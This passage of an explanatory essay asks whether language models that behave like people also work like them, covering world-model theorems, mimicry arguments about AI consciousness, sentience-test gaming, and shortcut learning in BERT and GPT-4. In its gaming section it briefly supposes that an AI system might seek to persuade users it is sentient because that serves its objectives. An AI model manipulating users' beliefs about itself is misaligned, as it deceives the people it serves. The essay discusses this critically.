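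The theorem constrains real models less tightly because they are not perfect predictors. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on tokens that five hidden processes produced jointly. Tracking the five processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each separately takes only 10 and loses no information if the processes are independent. The networks ended up using about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate tracking lost information, the networks still started by tracking them separately and only gradually added dimensions. Early in training, they therefore failed to distinguish some histories that a perfect predictor must distinguish.

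Tracking is also partial in more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write natural-looking prose while a hidden variable with eight possible values nudged its choice of words. From one token to the next, the variable usually kept its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on this text. A probe of the small model's activity identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked and 12.5% for random guessing. But a control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any value, scored 52% on the same documents. So most of the small model's success came from recognizing the current value, and only a little from learning how the variable moves.

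### What capable agents must encode

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that, under certain conditions, even a system that only acts and never explicitly predicts anything must have a model of the world.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, like "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to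 a certain next state. From the policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it half the time, so P = 0.5, and that the agent acts optimally (δ = 0) on goals with up to 201 subgoals. The bound is √(0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05, so the estimate of P must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to about 0.07.

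We give the agent either-or goals. For each one, it commits to one of two outcomes, "the door opens at most *k* times in *n* pushes" or "it opens more than *k* times", and then makes the pushes. A competent agent should choose the second outcome when *k* is small and the first when *k* is large. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by *n*, is roughly *P*.

The bound is weak for rare events. If the door opens only one time in a hundred, the bound allows even an optimal agent an error of about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself. So the agent might not need to model the door opening at all.

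Goals must also extend beyond the next step. If an agent only has to achieve something with its next action, Richens and colleagues can construct a policy that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Such an agent needs no model, and nobody could learn anything about those probabilities from its policy. This makes the result more informative than a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, under which even a policy of always doing the same thing counts as a model.

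The researchers also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The estimate depends only on the policy, so two agents with the same policy yield the same estimate, however differently they work inside. A stored list of the best action for every history and goal would "contain" the same world model as an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

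Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to the mechanism by considering an agent's memory. The agent sees only part of the situation and has to bet on what will happen if it takes certain actions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another. If both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it must bet the same way after each, or randomize in the same way. It will then win half its bets on average, when it could have won 80%. An agent that does nearly as well as possible can't have the same memory state for many such pairs of histories.

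Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that are not told which environment they are in. For example, a driver who reaches similar empty junctions in London and Paris must keep left in London and right in Paris, so something in the driver's memory must differ between the two cities. They point out that this difference alone is not enough to recover the full workings of either environment.

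Nayebi's fifth corollary is the most relevant to imitation because it compares two agents. For each possible bet, a history may call for a confident yes, a confident no, or neither. An agent is *minimal* if its memory merges all histories that call for the same pattern of answers. The corollary assumes that two minimal agents come arbitrarily close to the best possible score on the same set of bets. It also assumes that whenever two histories differ in pattern, some bet calls for a confident yes after one and a confident no after the other. The agents' memories must then sort the tested histories into exactly the same classes, and a fixed codebook can translate either agent's memory into the other's.

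This is a version of Myhill and Nerode's result for agents that act under uncertainty, with similar limits. The codebook can be arbitrarily complicated, so one agent's memory could be an encrypted version of the other's. One agent might update its memory at every step while the other recalculates it from a full record. Simple yes-or-no bets don't always reveal how likely an agent thinks an event is, because it would answer yes at both 60% and 90%. Nayebi needs further bets to recover the probabilities, in which the agent chooses between the event and a lottery with known odds.

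### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, compare artificial networks with brains using what they call the contravariance principle, which is that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it and the more alike those systems are likely to be. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins expect those few to have more in common with the primate visual system.

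They call the principle a tautology, but only part of it is. On their definition, a harder task can't have more solutions than an easier one. The remaining solutions need not be similar to each other, however, even if there are few of them. Multiplying thousand-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but the school method and the Karatsuba–Ofman method work for both, and only a limit on time would rule out the slower one.

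Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close this gap with theorems about layered networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, called ReLU, passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The paper defines two kinds of similarity at a given layer:

- *Weak alignment*: a linear map (with an added constant) turns one network's activity into the other's. A unit in one network may correspond to a mixture of many units in the other.
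- *Strong alignment*: individual units match one to one, apart from their order and scale.

Neither term means the same as Pylyshyn's weak and strong equivalence. Weak alignment is already a claim about the inside of a network.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by counting how many units in a layer have a nonlinearity that makes a real difference to the task. For a given architecture, *m* is the smallest number of such units that any successful network can have in that layer. Their first theorem applies when two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and the units that the task relies on are not redundant. If the earlier layer has *d* units, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must match one to one between the networks. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match.

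A ReLU unit leaves a crease in the next layer's activity at the inputs where the unit's summed input crosses zero. A linear map of the kind that defines weak alignment can stretch or mix the activity but can't remove a crease. If the two networks still match after the nonlinear step, their creases must be in the same places, so their units must match.

That theorem assumes the internal similarity that an observer of behaviour wants to infer. The *zippering* theorem assumes much less similarity, only that two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer. This is close to a behavioural match if that layer is the output. The theorem implies that the networks are strongly aligned at every earlier layer in the comparison. It requires the layers to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is redundant or can be absorbed into the others. The networks must also use one of the standard nonlinearities,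 and their layers must correspond, although an extension allows for different depths. Even then, the conclusion can fail for a set of weights that has zero volume among all possible weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce weights in that set.

Exact alignment almost never occurs in practice, so they also prove an approximate version, in which a small mismatch at the last layer can grow by some factor with each step back through the layers. They don't calculate these factors. If each were 2, a mismatch could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers, and the theorem would guarantee little unless the outputs matched extremely closely. For transformers, they find that the running activity passed from each layer to the next aligns only weakly, while the units within each layer can match individually.

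Of these results, zippering most strongly supports the view that matching behaviour forces matching internals, because it extends from a network's output to its individual units. Whether it describes real systems depends on whether they are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models keep improving when developers add capacity, so the extra units are probably useful. This is reasonable evidence that networks use many of their units, but it doesn't show that few are redundant, and Yamins and Nayebi agree that the question needs measurement. They also suggest that brains might be minimal because of energy efficiency, which they call speculation.

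### Do people and their imitators meet the conditions?

A person is not a minimal system for producing conversation. Someone with a song stuck in their head, or a mild toothache, can give exactly the replies they would have given without it. An imitator can match those replies without having the song or the toothache. Language models don't seem to be minimal either, since their standard training objective doesn't directly penalize keeping equivalent histories apart, and the championship Othello network did keep them apart. If neither the person nor the model is minimal, the theorems about minimal systems don't apply directly. The weaker conclusion from the two nine-state devices still holds, so both systems draw at least the distinctions that their shared behaviour requires.

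Conversation can still test an enormous range of distinctions, many of them psychological, because a judge can ask about almost anything. Suppose the judge tells a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it, either while she watches or after she leaves. The judge then asks where Sally will look for the marble and whether she is surprised. An imitator that answers reliably must answer both questions differently for the two versions. Both a person and a good imitator therefore need something inside them that depends on whether Sally saw the move.

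The theorems don't establish what that something is. A person who heard the story has to remember it, but a transformer can access the whole text at every step, so it could work out what Sally saw afresh for each question without keeping a lasting record. The theorems also apply only to the tested tasks. Nayebi emphasizes that no result of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its goals never test. People use a lot of internal structure to balance, catch a ball or recognize a smell, and a text-only conversation tests that structure only through what people write about it.

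The requirement that both systems solve the same task is harder still to meet. Language models are trained to predict the next token in text written by millions of people, and human brains did not evolve for that task. Cao and Yamins expect different tasks, materials and energy limits to lead to different solutions, and they allow that some features of brains may be accidents of history. The tasks do overlap, since people and language models both have to deal with descriptions of the same world. Yamins and Nayebi cite evidence that networks trained on images and networks trained on text develop partly similar representations, though less similar than those of networks trained on the same task. Similarities between trained networks and brain recordings fit the same pattern. But nobody has yet derived this convergence across different tasks from a theorem.

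### Can a machine learn human behaviour at all?

All of this assumes that a machine could come to match people broadly. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) that learning from examples is not a practical way to get there. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of what a person did in a given situation. She has to find an algorithm, within a fixed length, that behaves as a person might at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in general without an unmanageable amount of computation. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", and that treating them as models of ourselves distorts our picture of human thought. If they are right, a trained system that seems to match people broadly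 does not actually do so.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. According to the proof, a method that could learn human behaviour could also solve a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable: given samples of inputs and outputs, decide whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or every short program does little better than a coin toss. But the samples in that problem can come from any source that a computer can simulate efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from people and still fail on data without that structure.

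Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though networks have done this successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. This objection seems decisive against the proof but, as Guerzhoy points out, it doesn't show that human behaviour *is* learnable. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like". It would also probably have to consider the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of rule they learn most easily. Those biases also affect whether a network shares internal structure with humans, because they help determine which of the many procedures that fit human data it learns.

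## What resemblance shows when a system was trained to resemble

Training favoured whatever procedure a language model learned from human text because the procedure's output matched the text. A quite different procedure with the same output would have done just as well. As the adding devices show, this affects how much we can infer from the match about how the model works.

Suppose one in five adding devices works in columns and the rest count up. You give one of them 47 + 38, and before it prints 85 it displays "carry the 1". Nine in ten column devices do this, but only one in a hundred counting devices, which have no carry to display. By Bayes' rule, the probability that yours works in columns is

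0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96

Now suppose the manufacturer finds that teachers like machines that show their working, and adds the message to counting devices until nine in ten of them display it too. This is easy to do. Two numbers produce a carry from the last column whenever the last digit of the sum is smaller than the last digit of the first number, so the device only has to compare 5 with 7. The probability becomes

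0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

Column devices display the message as often as before, but devices that don't work in columns are now just as likely to display it. The message is therefore no longer evidence for columns, but it isn't evidence against them either, so the probability that a device displaying it works in columns goes back to 0.2.

### Mimics

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use biology to explain when a sign loses its value in this way. Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes. In a rattlesnake, the rattle (which they would label S1) goes with a venomous bite (F). The gopher snake makes its similar noise (S2) because predators treat a rattle as a sign of venom and keep away. An animal or machine is a mimic when its S2 is best explained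 by the resemblance to S1 and a receiver's reaction to that resemblance, rather than by the presence of F in the mimic.

This excludes a lot of ordinary copying. If you keep your feet dry by crossing a stream on the same stones as the person ahead, you imitate them but don't mimic them, because staying dry doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. A mimic doesn't have to fool the receiver. Parrots, for example, don't fool their owners. A mimic can also have F. Viceroy butterflies look like toxic monarchs, and may be toxic to some predators too.

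Schwitzgebel and Pober then argue:

1. When something is a mimic, its S2 is not normally enough to show that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. Their outward signs of consciousness are best explained as copies of human signs, made for people who take such signs to indicate consciousness.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from features that normally indicate consciousness in people.

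The argument doesn't conclude that the systems lack consciousness, and it has the same structure if F is something else, such as knowledge or a particular inner process. A person who writes that Sacramento is the capital of California normally knows that it is. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we can't assume this of ChatGPT, because the first stage of training rewards only similarity to human text. If the text had been different, the model's answers would have been too, even if the world had been the same. A child who learns the word "blicket" and says it when she sees a blicket is also copying adults, but she says it because she recognizes the object.

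The second premise is easier to dispute, since developers also reward models for correct answers and for reaching goals. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that current systems are therefore not pure mimics. But they think imitation is still the main reason we can interpret the systems' output, and they would not apply the argument to a system trained mainly by acting in the world.

They argue that we should presume aliens with behaviour as sophisticated as ours are conscious unless we find some reason for doubt. They assume that such behaviour has evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and we would be inexplicably lucky if humans were the only conscious beings among the species that have it. Mimicry would be a reason for doubt, but it requires unusual conditions and is probably rare. They therefore reject the "parity principle" that an alien and a robot deserve the same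 verdict if they pass the same tests.

This applies the same formula to both, so it isn't a double standard. A machine that engineers built to greet people is much more likely to produce a friendly greeting without any friendliness behind it. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that if an alien and a robot were identical in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. But a system's history affects what we may conclude about its consciousness, even if history plays no part in making it conscious.

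However, their case for conscious aliens doesn't support inferring human-like workings from behaviour. They state that it does not assume that sophisticated behaviour requires any particular functional roles or internal structures. It would give us equal reason to presume that an alien with hydraulics in place of neurons is conscious.

### The gaming problem

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, reported that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch responded in an essay excerpted by York University's news site, YFile (2023). They point out that LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so we should expect it to produce believable descriptions whether or not it feels anything. They call this gaming, although it requires no intention to deceive. A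 passage that the LSE (2023) quoted adds that a system without sentience could have many objectives that would be easier to achieve if users thought it sentient. According to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, the same markers could mean either that the system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us.

Gaming can affect any test if people have written about what a good answer looks like. A model can describe how to carry digits because thousands of textbooks do. Anyone who publishes a list of signs of human-like reasoning adds it to the text that later models may learn from.

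Andrews and Birch also describe language model output that *would* be evidence. They imagine a model that kept returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when a user wanted advertising copy. People rarely answer such requests that way, so imitation would predict it much less well.

### Affirming the consequent

The cognitive scientists Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the inference from resemblance. They reconstruct a common line of reasoning in research on brains and artificial networks as follows:

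- If the model correlates with human behavioural or brain data, then it does what humans do. (P → Q)
- The model correlates with such data. (P)
- Therefore, the model does what humans do. (Q)

The argument is valid, so the fault must lie in a premise. Guest and Martin reject the conditional because of multiple realizability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, a clockwork clock and a digital one can look identical and keep the same time.

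They add that researchers don't treat the conditional as true when doing so is inconvenient. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so that a network classifies it as a gibbon, though people see no change. If P → Q were true, a network that fails to do what humans do could not correlate with human data either. Researchers don't draw that conclusion and instead say the network needs modifying. This seems right to them and to most people, but a network that sorts ordinary photographs much as people do and then classifies a panda as a gibbon is a counterexample to the conditional.

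Guest and Martin think that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data, but not the reverse. If they're right, inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that a clock is digital because it shows the time, as all digital clocks do. Arguing by analogy is no safer without further facts. Digital clocks show the time as clockwork clocks do, but they don't need winding. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample because all samples are alike in the relevant way, but we can't do the same with wax, because waxes vary in composition. We don't yet know whether brains and networks that give the same answers are more like samples of an element or pieces of wax.

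This is correct as a point about deduction, but most evidence in science fails the same test. A doctor who sees a rash typical of measles infers measles, although other illnesses can cause a similar rash. This is an inference to the best explanation, or abduction. It doesn't need to be deductively valid, because it is meant only to make the conclusion probable. Guest and Martin note that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, but they reply that it works only if we have good explanations to choose from, and that the study of brains and networks may not have reached that stage.

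In the odds formula, Q → P means that P(match | shared) is high. The mistake is to draw a conclusion from this without also estimating P(match | different). Someone who estimates both commits no fallacy, though the estimates may be poor.

### Is training a rival explanation?

In *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works*, Schwitzgebel (2024) gives an earlier version of the mimicry argument that is explicitly about best explanations. If mimicry best explains a system's outward signs, we can't use inference to the best explanation to conclude from those signs that the system is conscious.

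Training explains why a language model gives human-like answers, but not how, just as predators explain why gopher snakes shake their tails but not how their muscles do it. The process that produces the answers could still be like a person's. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow for this when they write that a mimic might acquire F as a means of producing S2. So the fact that a model was trained to give human-like answers doesn't directly count against its working as we do. The case that it does is weaker if training could easily have found a different process that gives the same answers. Comparing two digits, for example, was enough to produce the message "carry the 1".

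The philosopher Eddy Nahmias argues in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that a butterfly that evolved to copy the monarch's poisonousness, and not just its looks, would be poisonous, even if its poison had a different chemical structure. The best way to mimic a property may be to reproduce it. The resulting similarity could still be limited, since the two butterflies would have the same effect on predators through different chemistry.

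### The mimicry trap

In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro finds the same form of argument in the dismissal of animal intelligence and in much current scepticism about AI. Gilestro stresses that the comparison covers only the form of the error, not the wrongs involved.

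People fall into the trap when they decide in advance that some kind of being can't have a certain capacity. When it behaves in a way they would accept as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, they redescribe the behaviour as imitation, instinct or statistics. Any one redescription may be correct, but it becomes a trap when no possible evidence could change the verdict. Gilestro therefore challenges sceptics to name a measurable result that would persuade them before anyone obtains it, and to accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal.

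Schwitzgebel and Pober mostly meet this challenge. They describe a kind of training to which their argument would not apply, and they would accept an independent argument that a given behaviour requires F. However, they doubt that any argument for AI consciousness could currently win a consensus.

Gilestro also appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things exist than we need to. Someone who calls a performance mimicry claims that the performer lacks some property that the real thing has. If that property would make no difference to anything we could observe, the claim only serves to protect a verdict. This is a good objection to talk of "real" understanding that nobody can define or test for. It is much weaker against the doubt that a language model works as people do. The two kinds of adder differ in their speed and their mistakes, so anyone can check the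 claim that "it doesn't work in columns". Gilestro is writing about intelligence in the sense of a capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and two systems organized very differently could both have that capacity.

In another of Gilestro's examples, explorers recover a language model from an extraterrestrial probe. It is identical to one of ours, but nobody knows how it was made. Many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the same model from a company in California. Gilestro accepts that a system's construction is real evidence about it, but asks how much this should still count once we have plenty of evidence from its behaviour and internal activity. Gilestro proposes a Bayesian version of Turing's test, in which we set the prior probability using what we know about the mechanism, then update it based on behaviour.

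### Inferring processes from behaviour

The cognitive scientists Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, defend inference from behaviour more generally. They propose a behavioural inference principle: "If an agent displays behavior B, then it probably possesses cognitive process ..." They point out that we can't observe other people's computations and have little insight into our own. They argue that we attribute mental processes to people because this explains what they do, so it would be a double standard to demand evidence that a machine runs the right computation before attributing mental processes to it.

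Palminteri and Wu's principle supports only probable conclusions, which new evidence can overturn. They imagine an Athenian scientist who tests Putnam's Spartans, finds no sign of pain, and concludes that they feel none. She is wrong, but Palminteri and Wu think she has reasoned well from her evidence and should change her mind once she can record from the Spartans' brains. They can also hold the principle and still think, as they do, that today's language models are probably not conscious in the richer sense of the word.

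Palminteri and Wu explain our greater caution about machines by our priors: we think a machine is less likely to have the process, so we need more behavioural evidence to be convinced. But training a system to imitate us also raises the chance of seeing the behaviour when the process is absent, and more evidence of the same kind can't make up for that. Suppose the prior is only 0.001. Two independent signs, each 90 times as likely with the process as without it, raise the probability to 0.89. If training has made the signs equally likely either way, a thousand of them leave it at 0.001. Palminteri and Wu dismiss Block's machine because nobody could build one, but that objection doesn't apply to trained imitators, which already exist.

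Some critics of AI go further than the mimicry argument, and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in *any* AI system unless the system has some feature that theory connects with that ability. A popular candidate is symbol grounding, a link between words and the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, proves that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose the probability that a system understands language depends on whether it has grounding and whether it passes a test:

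| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has grounding | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lacks grounding | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both rows, systems that pass are more likely to understand than systems that fail. The rule requires passing to make no difference when we don't know whether a system has grounding. That can happen only if systems that pass have grounding less often than those that fail. For example, if 25% of systems that pass have grounding and 70% of those that fail do, the probability of understanding is 0.45 for both groups. Failing would then be evidence of grounding, even for a rubbish bin that fails because it doesn't answer our questions.

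Rushing also considers a weaker rule, which treats behaviour as very slight evidence unless we have a theoretical reason to take it more seriously. Rushing argues that this rule has the same defect in most cases unless we expect nearly every system to pass, and thinks that expectation is unreasonable because sophisticated behaviour is rare. Among systems trained on human text, though, human-sounding answers are common, so it is reasonable to treat passing an ordinary conversational test as weak evidence, even though failing one may be strong evidence. Rushing advises considering the ways a system might produce the behaviour and how probable each would make it. The mimicry argument is compatible with that advice, as long as its defenders apply it case by case.

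### When trained resemblance is still evidence

Training a system to produce a sign makes the sign useless as evidence of a trait only if a system without the trait could also have learned to produce it. Suppose you give your device three numbers to add, 27 + 38 + 19. The last column adds up to 24, so a schoolchild would carry 2. A counting device that chooses its message by comparing digits would display "carry the 1", because the 4 in 84 is less than the 7 in 27. If only one in ten counting devices would display the correct message, compared with nine in ten devices that add by columns, then a correct message raises the probability that your device adds by columns from 0.2 to about 0.69.

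Weak evidence adds up if the tests are varied enough. Suppose a system is 1.5 times as likely to pass each of ten independent tests if it has the trait as if it lacks it. Passing all ten multiplies the odds that it has the trait by about 58, which raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.94. But ten sums of three numbers are not independent tests, because one more rule would handle them all. A judge learns more by asking the system to add in another number system or find the mistake in a pupil's worksheet.

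Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that sufficiently demanding mimicry can require the mimic to have the real feature, F. The obvious way to behave reliably as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. Mimics and receivers can also enter an arms race, and a god-like receiver would accept only a mimic that actually had F. Most receivers are much easier to satisfy. The first stage of a language model's training applies a stricter test than any bird or chatbot user, though only to text, because it penalizes every wrong probability, including differences in wording that no reader would notice.

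Even varied and demanding tests leave some doubt about what the structure does. Suppose a manufacturer builds a device that gets its answers by counting but has a separate column adder to write the messages showing its working. The device would pass every test of that displayed working, but it would still print the right sums if you removed the column adder. Its behaviour shows that the structure is somewhere inside, but not that it has the same causal role as in someone who adds in columns.

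When a system has learned from examples, behaviour that departs from them is often better evidence of how it works than behaviour that closely matches them. In an experiment Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a reward. When the demonstrator was gone, they rolled the nearest ball, not the more distant one they had seen moved. Simple copying would have led them to the distant ball.

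It is harder to tell when a language model has gone beyond its training text, because the text is so large. Gilestro distinguishes checking whether particular answers were in the training data, which is good practice, from assuming they must have been, which no result could refute. As an example of the first, Gilestro cites researchers who ran a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. The agent found apparently new solutions to five, and the researchers searched its reasoning for signs that it had reproduced existing work. The search makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. The result is strong evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence that the agent works as mathematicians do, since a correct proof, like a correct sum, can come from very different procedures.

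Evidence of shared workings is therefore hard to get. The demands of the task may explain a model's right answers, and the model may have picked up people's peculiarities from text. The most useful evidence would be shared peculiarities that the training text doesn't record. Psychologists could invent a new kind of puzzle, note which wrong answers people give, and test a model before publishing any of this. If the model gave the same wrong answers in similar proportions, neither the task nor a stored example would explain the match. That would raise the odds of shared workings, though by less if the training text records people making the same pattern of mistakes on older puzzles.

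## Shortcut learning and tests on unfamiliar cases

New puzzles can also show that a system's right answers depend on the wrong cue. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when nobody in view knew the answer, because the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by the people watching.

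In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in machines. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on systematically different data. Engineers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. The test examples are new to the system, but any cue that happened to go with the right answer in training still goes with it in the test.

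In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules fit these pictures:

| Rule | New pictures of the same kind | Shapes moved | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
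| Go by position | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

All three rules work on the familiar kind of picture, so testing a network on more of these pictures can't show which rule it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes, their network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been relying on position. A network that passed both harder tests still might not recognize the shapes as people do. It could be counting sharp points, since a star has more than a crescent.

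Shortcuts also occur in practical systems. Some networks recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token in the image, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Animals use shortcuts too. Researchers found that rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour were smelling the paint.

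Geirhos and colleagues argue that people find it hard to imagine solving a difficult problem in any way but their own, so they tend to assume that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain what it does. This is good advice when the tests cover only familiar cases. It becomes less useful as the tests grow more varied, because a system would need many different shortcuts to pass them all, and those shortcuts may be a worse explanation than the ability.

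### Word overlap

Critics of language models often argue that they rely on surface statistics, meaning regularities in which words occur together, and have no model of the situations the words describe. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, devised a test of one such regularity. The system reads two sentences and has to decide whether the second must be true if the first is. Here are two items of the kind they used:

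- "The judge was paid by the actor." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? Yes.
- "The actor was paid by the judge." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? No.

In both items, the first sentence contains every word of the second. A system that answers yes whenever this is true will get the first item right and the second wrong.

They tested several systems, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It had learned the task from a standard collection of about 393,000 examples. The overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of these and the wrong one for only 261, so training rarely penalized BERT for following the rule. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, and BERT could get those right with a further shortcut.

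BERT scored 84% on the collection's own test. On the new items with complete overlap, it scored 95% when the second sentence followed and 16% when it did not. On passive sentences like the two above, the scores were 100% and 0%. The average of 95% and 16% is about 56%, which on its own would have looked like guessing, since guessing would have given 50%. The separate scores show that BERT was mostly following the rule that if the words overlap completely, the second sentence follows. Online workers judged a sample of items from the full test, which also covered two related rules. They scored 75% when the right answer was yes and 77% when it was no, so their mistakes probably did not come from the same rule.

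The researchers then added 30,000 examples like the test items to BERT's training, and it scored about 100% on every category. But it had probably replaced one shortcut with another instead of learning to understand passives. When the right answer was no for every passive in the added examples, BERT failed on every passive for which the answer was yes.

BERT's scores are out of date. Today's chatbots routinely handle much harder sentences than these, and nobody should expect them to fail because the words overlap. But researchers can still test for any suspected shortcut by finding cases in which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, and reporting the results on those cases separately.

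### Answers that sound ordinary

A language model may be able to do a task and still be swayed by surface statistics. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, because models first learn to predict the next word of internet text. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

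GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare variants of them. People online often use a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, and they mention it more than 100 times as often as one that shifts letters by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

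People can also favor probable answers. Someone who decodes a message by hand may guess the end of a word from its beginning, which helps with sensible sentences and causes mistakes with odd ones. The sentence about the apocalypse is stranger, because a person who lost their place in the alphabet would probably produce garbled letters, not a fluent sentence about something else. The findings are also stronger evidence because the researchers predicted them from the training objective beforehand. They conclude that we should study language models as a distinct kind of system, shaped by its own pressures, and not test them as if they were people.

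The same group later tested a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model that had also learned by reinforcement to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 closed most of the gaps between common and rare tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Some effects appeared only when the researchers made the task harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In some cases, o1 was equally accurate on common and rare tasks but wrote longer hidden reasoning for the rare ones.

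That preview is now more than two years old. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model might overcome the problem by running code, which current chatbots can often do. A short program can decode meaningless text as easily as meaningful text. Their figures show that the training objective affected earlier models and that better training reduced this effect without removing it, but they are not evidence of a gap in today's models.

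### A street map of Manhattan

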